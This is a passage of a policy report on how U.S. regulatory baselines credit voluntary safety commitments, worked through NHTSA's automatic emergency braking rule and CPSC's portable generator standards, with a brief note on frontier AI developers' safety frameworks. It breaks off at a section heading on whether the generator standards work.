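# How Voluntary Safety Commitments Count in the No-Rule Baseline of a Regulation: From Automatic Braking to Frontier AI

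## What a no-rule baseline is and where voluntary promises enter it

A U.S. federal agency that plans a major regulation must first estimate its benefits and costs. The agency sets out those estimates in a regulatory impact analysis, which also compares alternatives, such as a stricter rule or a later deadline. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires this analysis for the most significant rules. It also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to adopt a rule only after a reasoned finding that its benefits justify its costs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the analysis.

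Almost every figure in the analysis is the difference between what the agency expects to happen with the rule and what it expects to happen without it. The world without the rule is the baseline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation, and warns against confusing this with a comparison of before and after. If injuries from a machine are already falling because owners are scrapping old models, a before-and-after comparison would credit the rule with the whole decline. A comparison with the baseline excludes the part that scrapping would have caused anyway.

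When companies promise to do some of what a rule would require, the analyst has to decide how much of the promised measure to include in the baseline. The more the analyst includes, the smaller the effect attributed to the rule. For example, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required automatic emergency braking on new cars in 2024, it assumed a baseline in which carmakers were already fitting the technology, largely under a 2016 voluntary commitment.

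### The White House guidance and its two versions

Agencies take their method from Circular A-4, OMB's 2003 guidance on how to write a regulatory impact analysis. It defines the baseline as the agency's best assessment of the way the world would look without the proposed action. The agency may need to consider how the market will evolve, outside factors that affect benefits and costs, changes in regulation by this or any other government body, and how far companies comply with other rules. It may assume that the future will resemble the present if that is reasonable, though it must still allow for the future effect of existing government programmes. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would change the results significantly, OMB asks the agency to consider measuring the rule against several. The agency must measure benefits and costs against the same baseline, so it cannot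 measure the benefits against a world without voluntary promises and the costs against one in which companies have already paid to keep them.

Voluntary promises fall under the evolution of the market on OMB's list, which does not name them separately. The analyst has to forecast which cars will be on sale, and a carmaker that keeps a promise to fit a device changes that forecast.

Agencies have not always done this forecasting well. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, scored the analyses behind 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on how well they dealt with the baseline. On a scale of 0 to 5, the average was 2.4. Fifteen rules scored one, which suggested that the agency had asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence, and four scored zero. The scores are old, but they matter for promises because a reader of an unexplained baseline cannot tell whether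 the analyst assumed a company would keep its promise or ignored the promise.

In November 2023 OMB replaced the 2003 text. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the draft of the new circular with the old one and found that it kept many of the ideas on baselines, including the no-action baseline and most of the factors to consider. The final version, OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), described the baseline as an analytically reasonable forecast. It also told agencies writing their first rule under a new statute to normally compare it with the world without the statute. If a harm was likely to grow worse over time, agencies were to include that in the baseline, which may raise the rule's estimated benefits, its costs, or both.

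One addition addresses a case similar to voluntary promises, in which an agency issues a regulation after guidance that companies may follow but need not. OMB recommended two baselines for such a regulation: one that ignores the guidance, and a supplementary one that isolates what the regulation changes relative to it. It did so partly because companies may later behave differently from how they do at the time of the analysis. A company may likewise honour a voluntary commitment this year and drop it in three years. OMB also warned that an agency may be using two different baselines without noticing if it claims large effects in the rule's preamble but finds hardly any in its analysis.

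The added detail left some questions open. Whittington, who reviewed the draft, preferred the term "dynamic baseline" and pointed out that there is often no baseline that everyone accepts.

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules only from January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025. A year later Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the draft, still treated the revision as rescinded. An agency that writes an analysis in December 2026 therefore works from the 2003 text, unless OMB has changed course since then. The return to that text has a limited effect on how analysts treat voluntary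 promises. They have lost the explicit instruction about worsening harms and the worked examples, but a "best assessment" of the world already has to include a harm that is likely to grow, and the 2003 text also allows several baselines.

### Voluntary measures and early movers

EPA's guidelines for its own analysts address voluntary measures far more directly than OMB's government-wide guidance does. The guidelines do not bind other agencies, but they are the nearest thing to an official method. EPA notes that polluting firms sometimes cut emissions voluntarily to look good, to keep regulators away, to reduce legal risk, or to get the resources that come with a government programme. It tells analysts to account for these measures in the baseline and to state explicitly what they assume firms will do in future. Analysts can typically include reductions they expect to happen without the new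 rule. If they are unsure, EPA suggests a sensitivity analysis, which reruns the numbers under different assumptions.

The difficult case is anticipatory compliance, in which a company acts because it expects a rule and might stop if the rule never came. Suppose a factory installs better filters in 2024 because it expects a strict standard in 2026. An analyst who looks at the factory in 2025 sees the filters but no law requiring them, and could easily assume the factory would have installed them anyway. Under the earlier edition of the guidelines, EPA (2010), the analyst should ask what the factory would do if the strict standard never arrived. If it would keep running the filters, they belong in the baseline. If it would go back to the looser standard, the costs and benefits of the filters belong to the rule, even though the factory acted before the rule existed.

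The baseline also depends on when the analysis starts, which is normally when the agency issues the final rule or when the rule takes effect. EPA allows an earlier start if firms made significant changes in anticipation, such as the day the agency proposed the rule or the day the authorising statute became law. The analyst must then separate what firms did because of the coming rule from what they did for other reasons, which EPA concedes "will likely be difficult to do."

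EPA does not work through two complications. First, some anticipatory action is hard to undo, so actions taken for the same motive may not last equally long. A company that has redesigned a product will probably not pay to remove the safety feature, whereas one that merely hired extra inspectors can let them go next quarter. Second, "without the rule" can describe two situations. If companies made a promise to avoid regulation, they still have a reason to honour it when the regulator holds off on a rule but keeps watching. They lose that reason if the regulator permanently abandons the idea of regulating. The analyst has to say which situation the baseline describes.

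EPA is also strict about obligations that nobody has yet carried out. Some states have failed to set water quality standards that the law requires, so EPA has stepped in. It leaves the state standards out of the baseline despite the legal duty, because it assumes the state will not issue them. There is a reasonable case for counting them only if the state would issue them without EPA. Similarly, analysts cannot simply assume that firms will meet an international standard, and must justify any claim that firms would do so on their own. If a legal duty is not enough to put an action in the baseline, it is hard to see why a voluntary promise should be.

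EPA tells analysts to include a baseline that assumes full compliance with existing federal rules, and to analyse weaker compliance where monitoring or enforcement evidence supports it. For a 2008 rule on lead paint in renovation work, EPA assumed that 75 per cent of firms would comply, based on the construction industry's record with earlier workplace health and safety rules. The assumption of full compliance exists largely to prevent double counting, because an earlier analysis has already counted the existing rule's benefits. No earlier analysis has counted the benefits of a voluntary promise, and no inspector enforces it. Analysts therefore shouldn't assume full compliance with voluntary promises, but they could estimate a compliance rate from an industry's record.

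When the data are too thin for an estimate, EPA's 2010 edition allows analysts to fall back on a baseline of current regulations alone, which leaves out the voluntary reductions even though they may be real. When the uncertainty is large, several baselines are more informative than one. EPA used several in 2019, when it repealed its 2015 rule on which waters federal law protects. It was unclear how far states would choose to regulate their waters to the 2015 standard, and the answer changed the estimates dramatically, so EPA presented a range of results under different assumptions about the states.

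The baseline consists of the behaviour that the analyst expects without the rule, and a promise matters as evidence about that behaviour. If one company fits a safety device because it signed a pledge and another fits the same device because its customers insist, both devices count equally, provided both companies would carry on without the rule. If a third company signs the pledge but fits no device, its signature adds nothing to the baseline. The reason for the behaviour matters only because it helps the analyst judge whether the behaviour would last.

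### What happens to a rule's benefits and costs

The size of this effect is clearest in two power plant regulations that EPA issued five days apart in March 2005, neither of which involved voluntary promises. The first was mainly about sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, but the equipment it called for also caught some mercury. The second was about mercury. Because the first rule was already final, EPA included its mercury reductions in the baseline for the second, which made the second rule's estimated reduction much smaller.

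A voluntary measure has the same effect. Suppose that a type of machine causes injuries worth $100 million a year, and an agency is considering a rule to require a cut-off switch. The switch would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, and fitting it to every machine would cost $30 million a year. All the manufacturers have promised to fit the switch anyway. The agency must decide how much credit to give these promises, meaning the share of the promised risk reduction, from 0 to 1, that it counts as happening without the rule. Small and large machines each cause half of the injuries, but the switch would cost $5 million a year for all the small machines and $25 million for all the large ones.

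| What the agency expects without the rule | Benefits of the rule | Costs of the rule | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manufacturer fits the switch (credit 0) | $80m | $30m | $50m |
| Half of the machines of each size get it (credit 0.5) | $40m | $15m | $25m |
| All small machines get it, and no large ones (credit 0.5) | $40m | $25m | $15m |

With a credit of 0.5 spread evenly, the rule's benefits and costs both fall by half. Manufacturers still spend the other $15 million, which remains a cost to society but no longer counts as a cost of the rule. The rule's safety benefit per dollar stays the same.

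In the bottom row, manufacturers have kept the cheap part of their promise but not the expensive part. The rule's benefits fall by half as before, but most of its costs remain. EPA's 2010 guidelines describe the same pattern among firms that disobey existing rules. If firms fail to comply at random, the ratio of a later rule's benefits to its costs stays the same, but if they fail to comply where compliance is expensive, the later rule's net benefits can even change sign. An analyst who credits a promise therefore needs to know how much of it companies keep and which parts.

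Costs that do not shrink as the credit rises have a similar effect. Suppose the split is even again, but the rule also requires inspections that cost $5 million a year, however many machines already have the switch. At a credit of 0.9, the rule's benefits and costs are both $8 million. At any higher credit, its costs exceed its benefits. EPA calls a value like 0.9 here a switch point, where the recommended decision would change.

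An agency can give a voluntary promise too much credit or too little. If it gives a credit of 0.5 and the manufacturers then abandon the switch altogether, the rule was worth $50 million a year, but the agency estimated $25 million or less. If it gives no credit and the manufacturers would have kept their word, it attributes to the rule the benefits and costs of switches that they would have provided anyway.

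Analysts also have to predict what firms will do under the rule. Some manufacturers might have promised a better switch than the rule requires. EPA's 2010 edition tells analysts that they should generally not expect such firms to keep exceeding the standard once it exists, unless a model of the firms' motives supports it. Firms that acted early to dissuade the regulator will probably fall back to the legal minimum. For those firms, a weak rule could leave the public worse off than the promise would have, and a careful analysis would subtract that loss from the benefits.

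### Four factors, and the case of frontier AI

How much a promise should change a baseline depends on its coverage, stringency, adherence and durability. Coverage is the share of the risk that lies with companies that have made the promise, so a pledge signed by nineteen of twenty companies has poor coverage if the twentieth makes the dangerous product. Stringency is how much risk the promised measure would remove if companies carried it out fully. Adherence is how fully companies do what they promised. Durability is how likely the promise is to stay in force, unweakened, over the years the analysis covers. Evidence of poor adherence or doubtful durability is a reason to discount the promise, which means giving it less credit in the baseline.

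These terms also apply to newer promises by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developers publish policies, called safety frameworks, that state which dangerous capabilities they test for, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The policies also state which safeguards the developers will then apply, from tighter security around a model to holding back its release. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developers wrote these documents and can rewrite them, although state and European lawmakers have begun to attach legal duties to them. If a federal agency proposed a rule for frontier AI, its analysts would have to forecast what the developers would do without it, over years in which the models, and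 perhaps the harm they could do, would keep growing. Unlike the agency in the example, they would have no yearly toll of injuries against which to check whether the promised measures work.

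## Automatic emergency braking: the commitment NHTSA counted

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a car's cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. Some systems respond only to a vehicle ahead, while others also respond to pedestrians. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made the technology compulsory in the United States. According to the rule, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019, and motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians that year.

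Almost the whole car industry had promised to fit AEB eight years before the rule, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had to decide how much of that promise to count in its baseline. When it estimated the rule's costs, it assumed that every new vehicle would have AEB even without the rule, but would need better software to comply.

### What twenty carmakers promised

In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, challenged carmakers to make AEB a standard feature voluntarily. The U.S. Department of Transportation named ten companies that had agreed to make it available to all new-car buyers and to settle the details in the following months. By March 2016 twenty companies, with more than 99 per cent of the U.S. market, had agreed. IIHS (2016) announced that they would make AEB standard on virtually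 all cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by September 1, 2022. The deadline for trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds was September 1, 2025.

The companies promised only modest performance. Under the terms in NHTSA's (2016) fact sheet, a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two IIHS track tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore approach a stationary target at 25 mph, hit it at 15 mph and pass. The companies also promised a collision warning that met some of NHTSA's existing requirements on timing, but they promised nothing about pedestrians. IIHS estimated that AEB meeting these terms would still reduce rear-end crashes by 40 per cent.

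Officials presented the promise as a faster route than regulation (Lowy, 2016, *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, Associated Press). NHTSA thought it could not realistically have a requirement in place before 2025, three years after the companies' main deadline. IIHS estimated that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years. The baseline for this estimate was regulation arriving in 2025, whereas the baseline for the 2024 rule included the promise.

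That forecast was too optimistic about how soon regulation would come. NHTSA did not issue its rule until 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, seven years after the main voluntary deadline. The two deadlines aren't quite comparable, because the rule requires far more than the companies had promised. The promise may also have made it easier for NHTSA to wait. If so, the voluntary approach caused some of the later delay, which the 2016 estimate did not account for.

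The promise came with a way of checking progress. Each company wrote a commitment letter and submitted a report every year, and NHTSA undertook to post both in a public online docket. NHTSA and IIHS published annual updates, and Consumer Reports helped them monitor the companies. The companies had to attest that their systems met the performance terms, but anyone could check whether a new car had AEB. It is much harder to check an AI developer's internal safeguards.

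### How far they kept it

In their first update, NHTSA and IIHS reported that four of the twenty companies had made AEB standard on more than half of their 2017 models. A year later, NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* reported that ten companies had passed the halfway mark, with Tesla at 100 per cent and Mercedes-Benz and Volvo at 93 per cent or higher. By August 2019, NHTSA counted four companies, Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz, that had met the commitment three years early. In its 2020 update, NHTSA said that carmakers were building about five million more vehicles a year with AEB than when the effort began.

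Heavier trucks lagged. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* lists AEB on 62 per cent of Ford's vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, 11 per cent of Fiat Chrysler's, 9 per cent of Nissan's, and none of General Motors' or Mercedes-Benz's. None of these companies had broken its promise, since the deadline for heavier vehicles was still years away. But an analyst who applied the rate for ordinary cars to the whole fleet would have greatly overestimated how many of these trucks had AEB.

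According to NHTSA's 2024 rule, about 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB. Cars.com reported in *IIHS, Consumer Reports* that all twenty companies eventually met the commitment, but that five of them, including General Motors and Kia, did so only in 2023. The companies had promised to finish no later than NHTSA's 2022 reporting year, which began on September 1, 2022. Whether those five were late depends on whether the promise is read strictly, as requiring them to finish by that day, or loosely, as giving them until the reporting year ended the following summer.

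Either way, this is a strong record for an unenforceable promise. Its coverage was nearly complete, and adherence was about 90 per cent around the deadline and close to full a year later. It is less clear how much of this the promise caused. NHTSA began recommending AEB in its New Car Assessment Program, the five-star ratings for car buyers, with 2018 models. From 2016, Consumer Reports gave extra points to models with AEB as standard. Some companies might have fitted AEB for the ratings alone.

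For the baseline, the reason carmakers fitted AEB matters only because it helps predict whether they would keep fitting it without a rule. The ratings programme continued after the commitment's deadline, which suggests that they would.

The ratings also showed that having AEB did not guarantee that it worked well. Using carmakers' sales projections for the 2022 model year, NHTSA estimated that only about 65 per cent of new vehicles met the ratings programme's tests for braking behind another vehicle. Since 90 per cent had AEB, this suggests that about a quarter of new vehicles had systems that could not pass, or had not been shown to pass, those tests.

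### The 2024 rule and its costs

The rule covers cars, vans, pickups and other light vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. In tests, a vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph if the driver is braking, and at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness, and must not brake hard for harmless things such as a steel plate in the road. NHTSA called the requirements technology-forcing, meaning most vehicles on sale could not yet meet them.

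The cost estimate depends on a single sentence about the baseline. NHTSA compared a world in which all new light vehicles have AEB "with no performance standard" to one in which they all have AEB that meets the standard. The estimate therefore mostly excluded the cost of putting cameras and radar in cars and counted only the cost of improving them.

NHTSA's 2023 proposal assumed that better software alone would be enough. After carmakers and others objected, the agency kept the software cost for every new vehicle and added the cost of a radar, as a second sensor, for 5 per cent of them. It based that share on how many vehicles in its own test data and ratings reports had only a single camera, and on talks with Bosch, a large supplier of these systems. Software came to $282.20 million a year and hardware to $71.86 million, for a total of $354.06 million in 2020 dollars. GAO, which audits federal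 agencies for Congress, put the cost at around $23 per vehicle in its summary of the rule. At that rate the estimate covers about 15 million vehicles a year, with software at roughly $18 per vehicle and the radar at a little over $90 for each vehicle that needs one.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, argued that NHTSA had underestimated the changes needed. It said that companies could not know whether software would be enough until they had reviewed their whole systems, and that existing electronics might not cope with extra sensors. NHTSA responded by extending the deadline from three or four years after the rule to five, so that companies could make changes in their normal design cycles. Its estimate of the share of vehicles needing new hardware remained a weak point. If every new vehicle needed the extra radar, hardware would cost about $1.4 billion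 a year, bringing the total to about $1.7 billion. That total is nearly five times NHTSA's figure but less than a third of its lower benefit estimate.

### The benefits

NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths over the lifetime of one year's vehicles, 124 in rear-end crashes and 238 among pedestrians. It estimated that the rule would also prevent about 24,300 injuries, nearly nine in ten of them in rear-end crashes.

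NHTSA then converted these numbers into dollars. It valued each death avoided at about $11.9 million and each of the most severe survivable injuries at about $6.4 million, with lower values for lesser injuries. These values cover the loss of life or health and practical costs such as emergency services and traffic congestion. The benefits totaled $9.19 billion, including $4.32 billion from avoided deaths. Because the vehicles will prevent crashes over many years, NHTSA discounted future benefits, which reduced the total to $7.61 billion at a rate of 3 per cent a year and $6.18 billion at 7 per cent. Subtracting the $354 million cost leaves net benefits of $7.26 billion and $5.82 billion.

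NHTSA also estimated the effects of weaker and stronger versions of the rule. The middle column combines deaths and injuries by converting injuries into an equivalent number of lives.

| What the rule would require | Equivalent lives saved per year | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a vehicle ahead | 314 to 388 | $3.40bn to $4.28bn |
| Also braking for pedestrians in daylight | 384 to 473 | $4.23bn to $5.30bn |
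| Also braking for pedestrians in darkness (the final rule) | 517 to 638 | $5.82bn to $7.26bn |
| Also braking for pedestrians while turning | 555 to 684 | $4.18bn to $5.73bn |

The version that includes turning would save the most lives, but NHTSA assumed it would require two more cameras, and the extra cost outweighed the extra benefits. The pedestrian requirements, which were not part of the 2016 promise, account for $2.4 billion to $3 billion of the final rule's net benefits, or about two-fifths.

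### Whether the benefits start from the same baseline

NHTSA estimated costs against a baseline in which every new vehicle already has AEB. Under Circular A-4, it should estimate benefits against the same baseline.

The rule's benefits summary gives only totals, and the effectiveness estimates behind them are in the Final Regulatory Impact Analysis, in docket NHTSA-2023-0021. The totals still allow a rough check. NHTSA started from crashes between 2016 and 2019, when few vehicles on the road had AEB. In those years, rear-end crashes of the relevant kind caused an average of 394 deaths and 142,611 injuries a year. The rule would prevent 124 of those deaths (31 per cent) and 21,649 of those injuries (15 per cent).

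An estimate of 15 per cent would be surprisingly low if NHTSA were comparing against cars with no AEB. IIHS estimated in 2020 that vehicles with existing AEB have 50 per cent fewer crashes of this type, and a stricter standard should do at least as well. The estimate makes more sense if NHTSA counted only the improvement over existing systems. The higher figure for deaths is also consistent with this, because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds, where basic systems are least effective.

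For pedestrians too, NHTSA's figure is lower than the estimated effect of the systems that carmakers were already fitting. NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 2,672 of 17,689 injuries a year, or 15 per cent, while IIHS had estimated that existing systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent.

This check is only suggestive. The IIHS figures are for crashes and NHTSA's are for injuries, and a system can prevent many minor crashes without preventing many injuries. NHTSA may also have estimated a smaller effect for reasons unrelated to the baseline. The agency did say that it had adjusted the historical crash figures for other vehicle safety rules that had recently taken effect, which avoids counting the same lives twice, but it did not mention voluntary measures in that statement.

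Even a serious mistake here would not have changed the decision. At the 7 per cent discount rate, the benefits would have to fall by 94 per cent to equal the $354 million cost. Even if half of the benefits came from systems that carmakers would have fitted anyway, the rule would still have net benefits of about $2.7 billion.

### From 90 per cent to 100 per cent

NHTSA observed that 90 per cent of vehicles had AEB, but it used a baseline of 100 per cent. Either the voluntary commitment or a 2021 law might explain the difference.

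The commitment explains most of it. A baseline is a forecast, and the rule does not apply to most manufacturers until September 2029. The carmakers that had not finished in 2022 did so in 2023, and the commitment for heavier trucks ran to 2025. If the companies kept the second part as well as the first, nearly every vehicle the rule covers would have AEB several years before the rule took effect. NHTSA described the no-rule alternative as one in which manufacturers "would continue to add AEB systems voluntarily." In its environmental review of the rule, it also said that manufacturers had already largely introduced AEB on their own.

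The commitment does not quite reach 100 per cent, however, because the companies promised to equip "virtually all" of their vehicles and accounted for slightly less than the whole market. NHTSA knew of twelve small manufacturers, some of which make a few very expensive cars. The gap is probably a percentage point or two, which the agency could reasonably have ignored.

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, signed in November 2021, could close that gap. It directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue a rule requiring AEB on all passenger vehicles. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA interpreted the law as requiring AEB on every vehicle but leaving the performance requirements to the agency. It did not read the law as requiring pedestrian braking. A world with AEB on every vehicle and no performance standard is therefore close to the minimum that Congress ordered, as NHTSA understood it.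 On this view, the baseline separates what Congress had already decided from what the agency chose to add.

The problem with this explanation is that the law placed a duty on the Secretary, not on carmakers. Without a rule, no company would have had to fit AEB. The law did mean that NHTSA could not choose the no-rule alternative, as the agency said, but an obligation to write a rule is not evidence of what companies would do without one.

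The law may have had an indirect effect, since carmakers knew from late 2021 that a requirement was coming. The last five companies to meet the commitment did so after that, and some of their effort could have been preparation for the requirement. That cannot explain the companies that finished in 2019 and 2020, before the law existed. The evidence suggests that voluntary adoption justified a baseline close to 100 per cent and that the law made it easier to round the figure up to 100.

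A baseline of 100 per cent made the rule look cheaper, but probably didn't make it look much better overall. With a baseline of 90 per cent, about 1.5 million vehicles a year would have needed a complete AEB system because of the rule. At an assumed $300 each, these systems would add about $460 million a year and more than double the estimated cost. The lower estimate of benefits would still be more than seven times the total cost, even before adding the benefits of giving those vehicles AEB for the first time.

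### Why the equipment counted and the performance did not

The commitment was nearly complete as a promise to fit equipment, but its tests stopped at 25 mph. Only 3 per cent of deaths and 9 per cent of injuries in rear-end crashes occur on roads with a speed limit below 30 mph. Full adherence would therefore have left most of the serious harm outside the tested range. Of the four factors, the commitment did well on coverage and adherence but poorly on stringency.

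The gap was wider for pedestrians. About 77 per cent of the pedestrians killed in frontal impacts with light vehicles in 2019 died in the dark. Many carmakers had fitted pedestrian braking without having promised to, but IIHS told NHTSA in a 2022 petition that these systems did not reduce pedestrian crashes on unlit roads at night. More than a third of pedestrian deaths happen in those conditions. Voluntary adoption was therefore adding equipment that did little for a large share of the pedestrians at risk.

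In 2020 NHTSA tested eleven 2019 and 2020 models by driving them at a stationary target at 45 mph, well above the speeds in the commitment. Three avoided the target at least once, though one of them did so in only one of five attempts. The other eight slowed by an average of 23 mph before hitting it. Carmakers had clearly gone further than they had promised, but most were still far from the standard NHTSA wanted.

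Newer cars did better. In 2023 NHTSA tested six models from that year in the dark against a pedestrian dummy. With low-beam headlights, four avoided a dummy crossing from the right, three avoided one standing still, and only one avoided a dummy walking along the road. With high beams, five avoided the crossing dummy, six the standing one and four the one walking along the road. The tests show, as NHTSA argued, that its standard was achievable. They also suggest that performance was improving before any rule required it.

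This makes the treatment of software look conservative. NHTSA counted a software upgrade for every new vehicle as a cost of the rule, which assumes that no carmaker would have written the better software anyway. IIHS and an association of mutual insurance companies told NHTSA that carmakers had made dramatic progress on pedestrian braking in a short time. If that progress would have continued until 2029 without the rule, the rule's true costs were lower than $354 million, and its true benefits were also lower than NHTSA estimated.

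NHTSA doubted that the market alone would equip the remaining vehicles. Carmakers had taken years to respond when the agency added lead-vehicle braking to the star ratings, and it expected pedestrian braking to take years too. It also doubted that past experience was a reliable guide, because pedestrian braking mainly protects people outside the car and buyers may be less willing to pay for it. It added that only about 70 per cent of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view cameras while it was merely encouraging them through its ratings programme.

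These are reasonable arguments against assuming full voluntary performance, but weaker ones for assuming no improvement at all, since 70 per cent is far from zero. NHTSA could have shown how much this assumption mattered by adding an estimate in which, say, a third or two-thirds of vehicles would have met the standard by 2029 without the rule. This would probably not have changed the conclusion. Even if all the software improvements had happened without the rule, and only the 5 per cent of vehicles that needed another radar remained, the hardware cost of about $72 million would have been small compared with any plausible benefit from bringing those vehicles up to the standard.

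NHTSA also expected many vehicles to meet the standard before the deadline because companies would redesign them in the meantime. Carmakers would design those vehicles knowing the deadline was coming, so much of that improvement would be due to the rule.

One unquantified benefit of regulation is that manufacturers must recall vehicles that fail a federal safety standard and fix them free of charge. NHTSA noted that a voluntary commitment could not impose this requirement. The rule therefore gives buyers a guarantee even for equipment that carmakers were already fitting. A baseline in which every vehicle has AEB gives this guarantee no value, because it assumes that no carmaker would ever remove the equipment. That assumption is fair for AEB, since the sensors also serve other functions and buyers now expect the feature.

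### The comparison with electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to help a driver keep control of a skidding car. When NHTSA required it in 2007, the agency took its baseline from carmakers' production plans, so it credited the rule only with vehicles that would not otherwise have had the system.

Counting voluntary adoption can greatly reduce a rule's estimated benefit. Suppose that a device would save 1,000 lives a year if every car had it, and that 70 per cent of cars would have it without a rule, the share that NHTSA later cited for stability control while that technology was in the ratings programme. An analyst who ignored voluntary adoption would credit the rule with saving 1,000 lives a year, while one who counted it would credit the rule with 300, assuming that cars without the device are as likely to crash as the others. The rule could save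 more than 300 if companies put safety equipment on expensive models first, because the cars without it may have younger drivers or cover more miles.

Carmakers choose suppliers and designs years in advance, so a production plan for the next few model years commits money, whereas a public promise may not. But plans are usually confidential, which makes them harder for outsiders to check, and if a company expects a rule, its plans may already reflect it. By contrast, anyone could compare companies' progress on the AEB commitment with a published target. By the time NHTSA wrote the AEB rule, it had several years of reports on whether companies were keeping the commitment, so it did not have to rely on the promise alone.

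The two rules also differ in what was left to regulate. The stability control rule mainly had to reach cars that lacked the system, so a higher baseline directly reduced the number of lives it could save. Most cars' AEB systems were not good enough, and improving them was the AEB rule's main task. If NHTSA had required only what carmakers had promised in 2016, a baseline of 100 per cent would have left the rule with almost no benefits or costs. Nearly all of the estimated 362 lives saved and $354 million in costs come from requiring systems to work at higher speeds, for pedestrians and in the dark.

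### Petitions, a lawsuit and a delay

After NHTSA published the performance standard in May 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker, Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, petitioned it to reconsider. Toyota and Volkswagen had signed the 2016 commitment. In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of the petitions. It clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but refused several other changes. It also treated a request from another company, Autotalks, as a petition for a new rule.

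On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. A few days later the new Trump administration ordered agencies to pause recent regulations for review. NHTSA (2025) responded by delaying the November amendments, which clarified the rule, until March 20, 2025. The delay did not move the original rule's September 2029 deadline.

The dispute gives some support to NHTSA's decision not to credit carmakers with high-speed performance. Companies that asked for more time to meet a standard, and whose association then challenged it in court, would probably not have met it in full by the same date without a rule. The evidence is limited, because a carmaker can intend to improve its product and still object to a federal standard, since missing the standard would lead to a recall, while missing its own target would let it try again with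 the next model.

If the court set the rule aside, the market would for a time resemble NHTSA's baseline, with AEB in almost every new vehicle and no federal standard for how well it works. This would be an imperfect test of the baseline, because the 2021 law would still require the Secretary to issue a rule, and carmakers would have reason to design for one.

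## Portable generators: a law that asks whether companies really comply

NHTSA could decide how much of the carmakers' promise to count, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees the safety of household goods, has less freedom. Before it may regulate a product, it must decide whether the industry's standard is good enough and whether companies follow it. It has spent years gathering evidence on both for portable generators.

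### The statutory test

Trade associations and testing organisations publish voluntary standards, which are technical specifications that manufacturers may follow or ignore. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires CPSC to rely on such a standard instead of writing its own if compliance would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. If CPSC reaches that conclusion while working on a rule, section 9 of the Act requires it to stop and announce that it will rely on the standard. The Act also requires CPSC to monitor whether companies comply.

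To issue a final rule in an industry that has adopted a voluntary standard, CPSC must therefore find that at least one condition fails. If its evidence is too thin to show this, it cannot issue the rule. EPA's advice for baselines has the opposite effect, because it lets analysts leave voluntary reductions out when the data are poor.

The Act sets no percentage for "substantial compliance", and CPSC's discussion of compliance among generator makers cites no court ruling on the phrase. The proposal cites a 1979 case about a different part of the Act, in which a federal appeals court held that Congress had required CPSC to make a judgement. In practice CPSC looks mainly at what share of the products sold comply, not what share of companies do. It also considers whether that share is likely to grow and whether deaths are falling.

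### Two standards for one hazard

People often use portable generators when a storm cuts off their electricity. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour or smell, which can kill if someone runs the generator in a garage or basement. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023), a generator emits carbon monoxide at hundreds of times the rate of a car. CPSC knew of at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 to 2021, an average of 74 a year, and the average for 2017 to 2019 was 85.

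CPSC began working on a rule in 2006 and in November 2016 proposed limiting carbon monoxide emissions according to engine size. Two voluntary standards followed in 2018. UL, a safety-testing organisation, published UL 2201 in January, and the Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) published G300 in April. Both require a sensor that shuts the engine off when carbon monoxide builds up nearby, but UL 2201 requires shutoff at lower concentrations and also limits the engine's emissions. In 2023 CPSC proposed a new rule that combined parts of both standards.

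| | UL 2201 (2018) | PGMA G300 (2018) | CPSC's 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limit | 150 grams an hour | None | 150 grams an hour |
| Shut-off at an instantaneous reading of | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shut-off at a 10-minute average of | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Rules to keep the shut-off working | No | Yes | Yes, mostly from G300 |

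PGMA started writing its carbon monoxide requirements in late 2016, around the time CPSC proposed its first rule. Manufacturers then told CPSC that a shut-off was more feasible than the proposed emission limits. G300 therefore looks at least partly like an attempt to prevent regulation, which makes it harder to know what manufacturers would do if the threat of a rule disappeared.

### Whether the standards work

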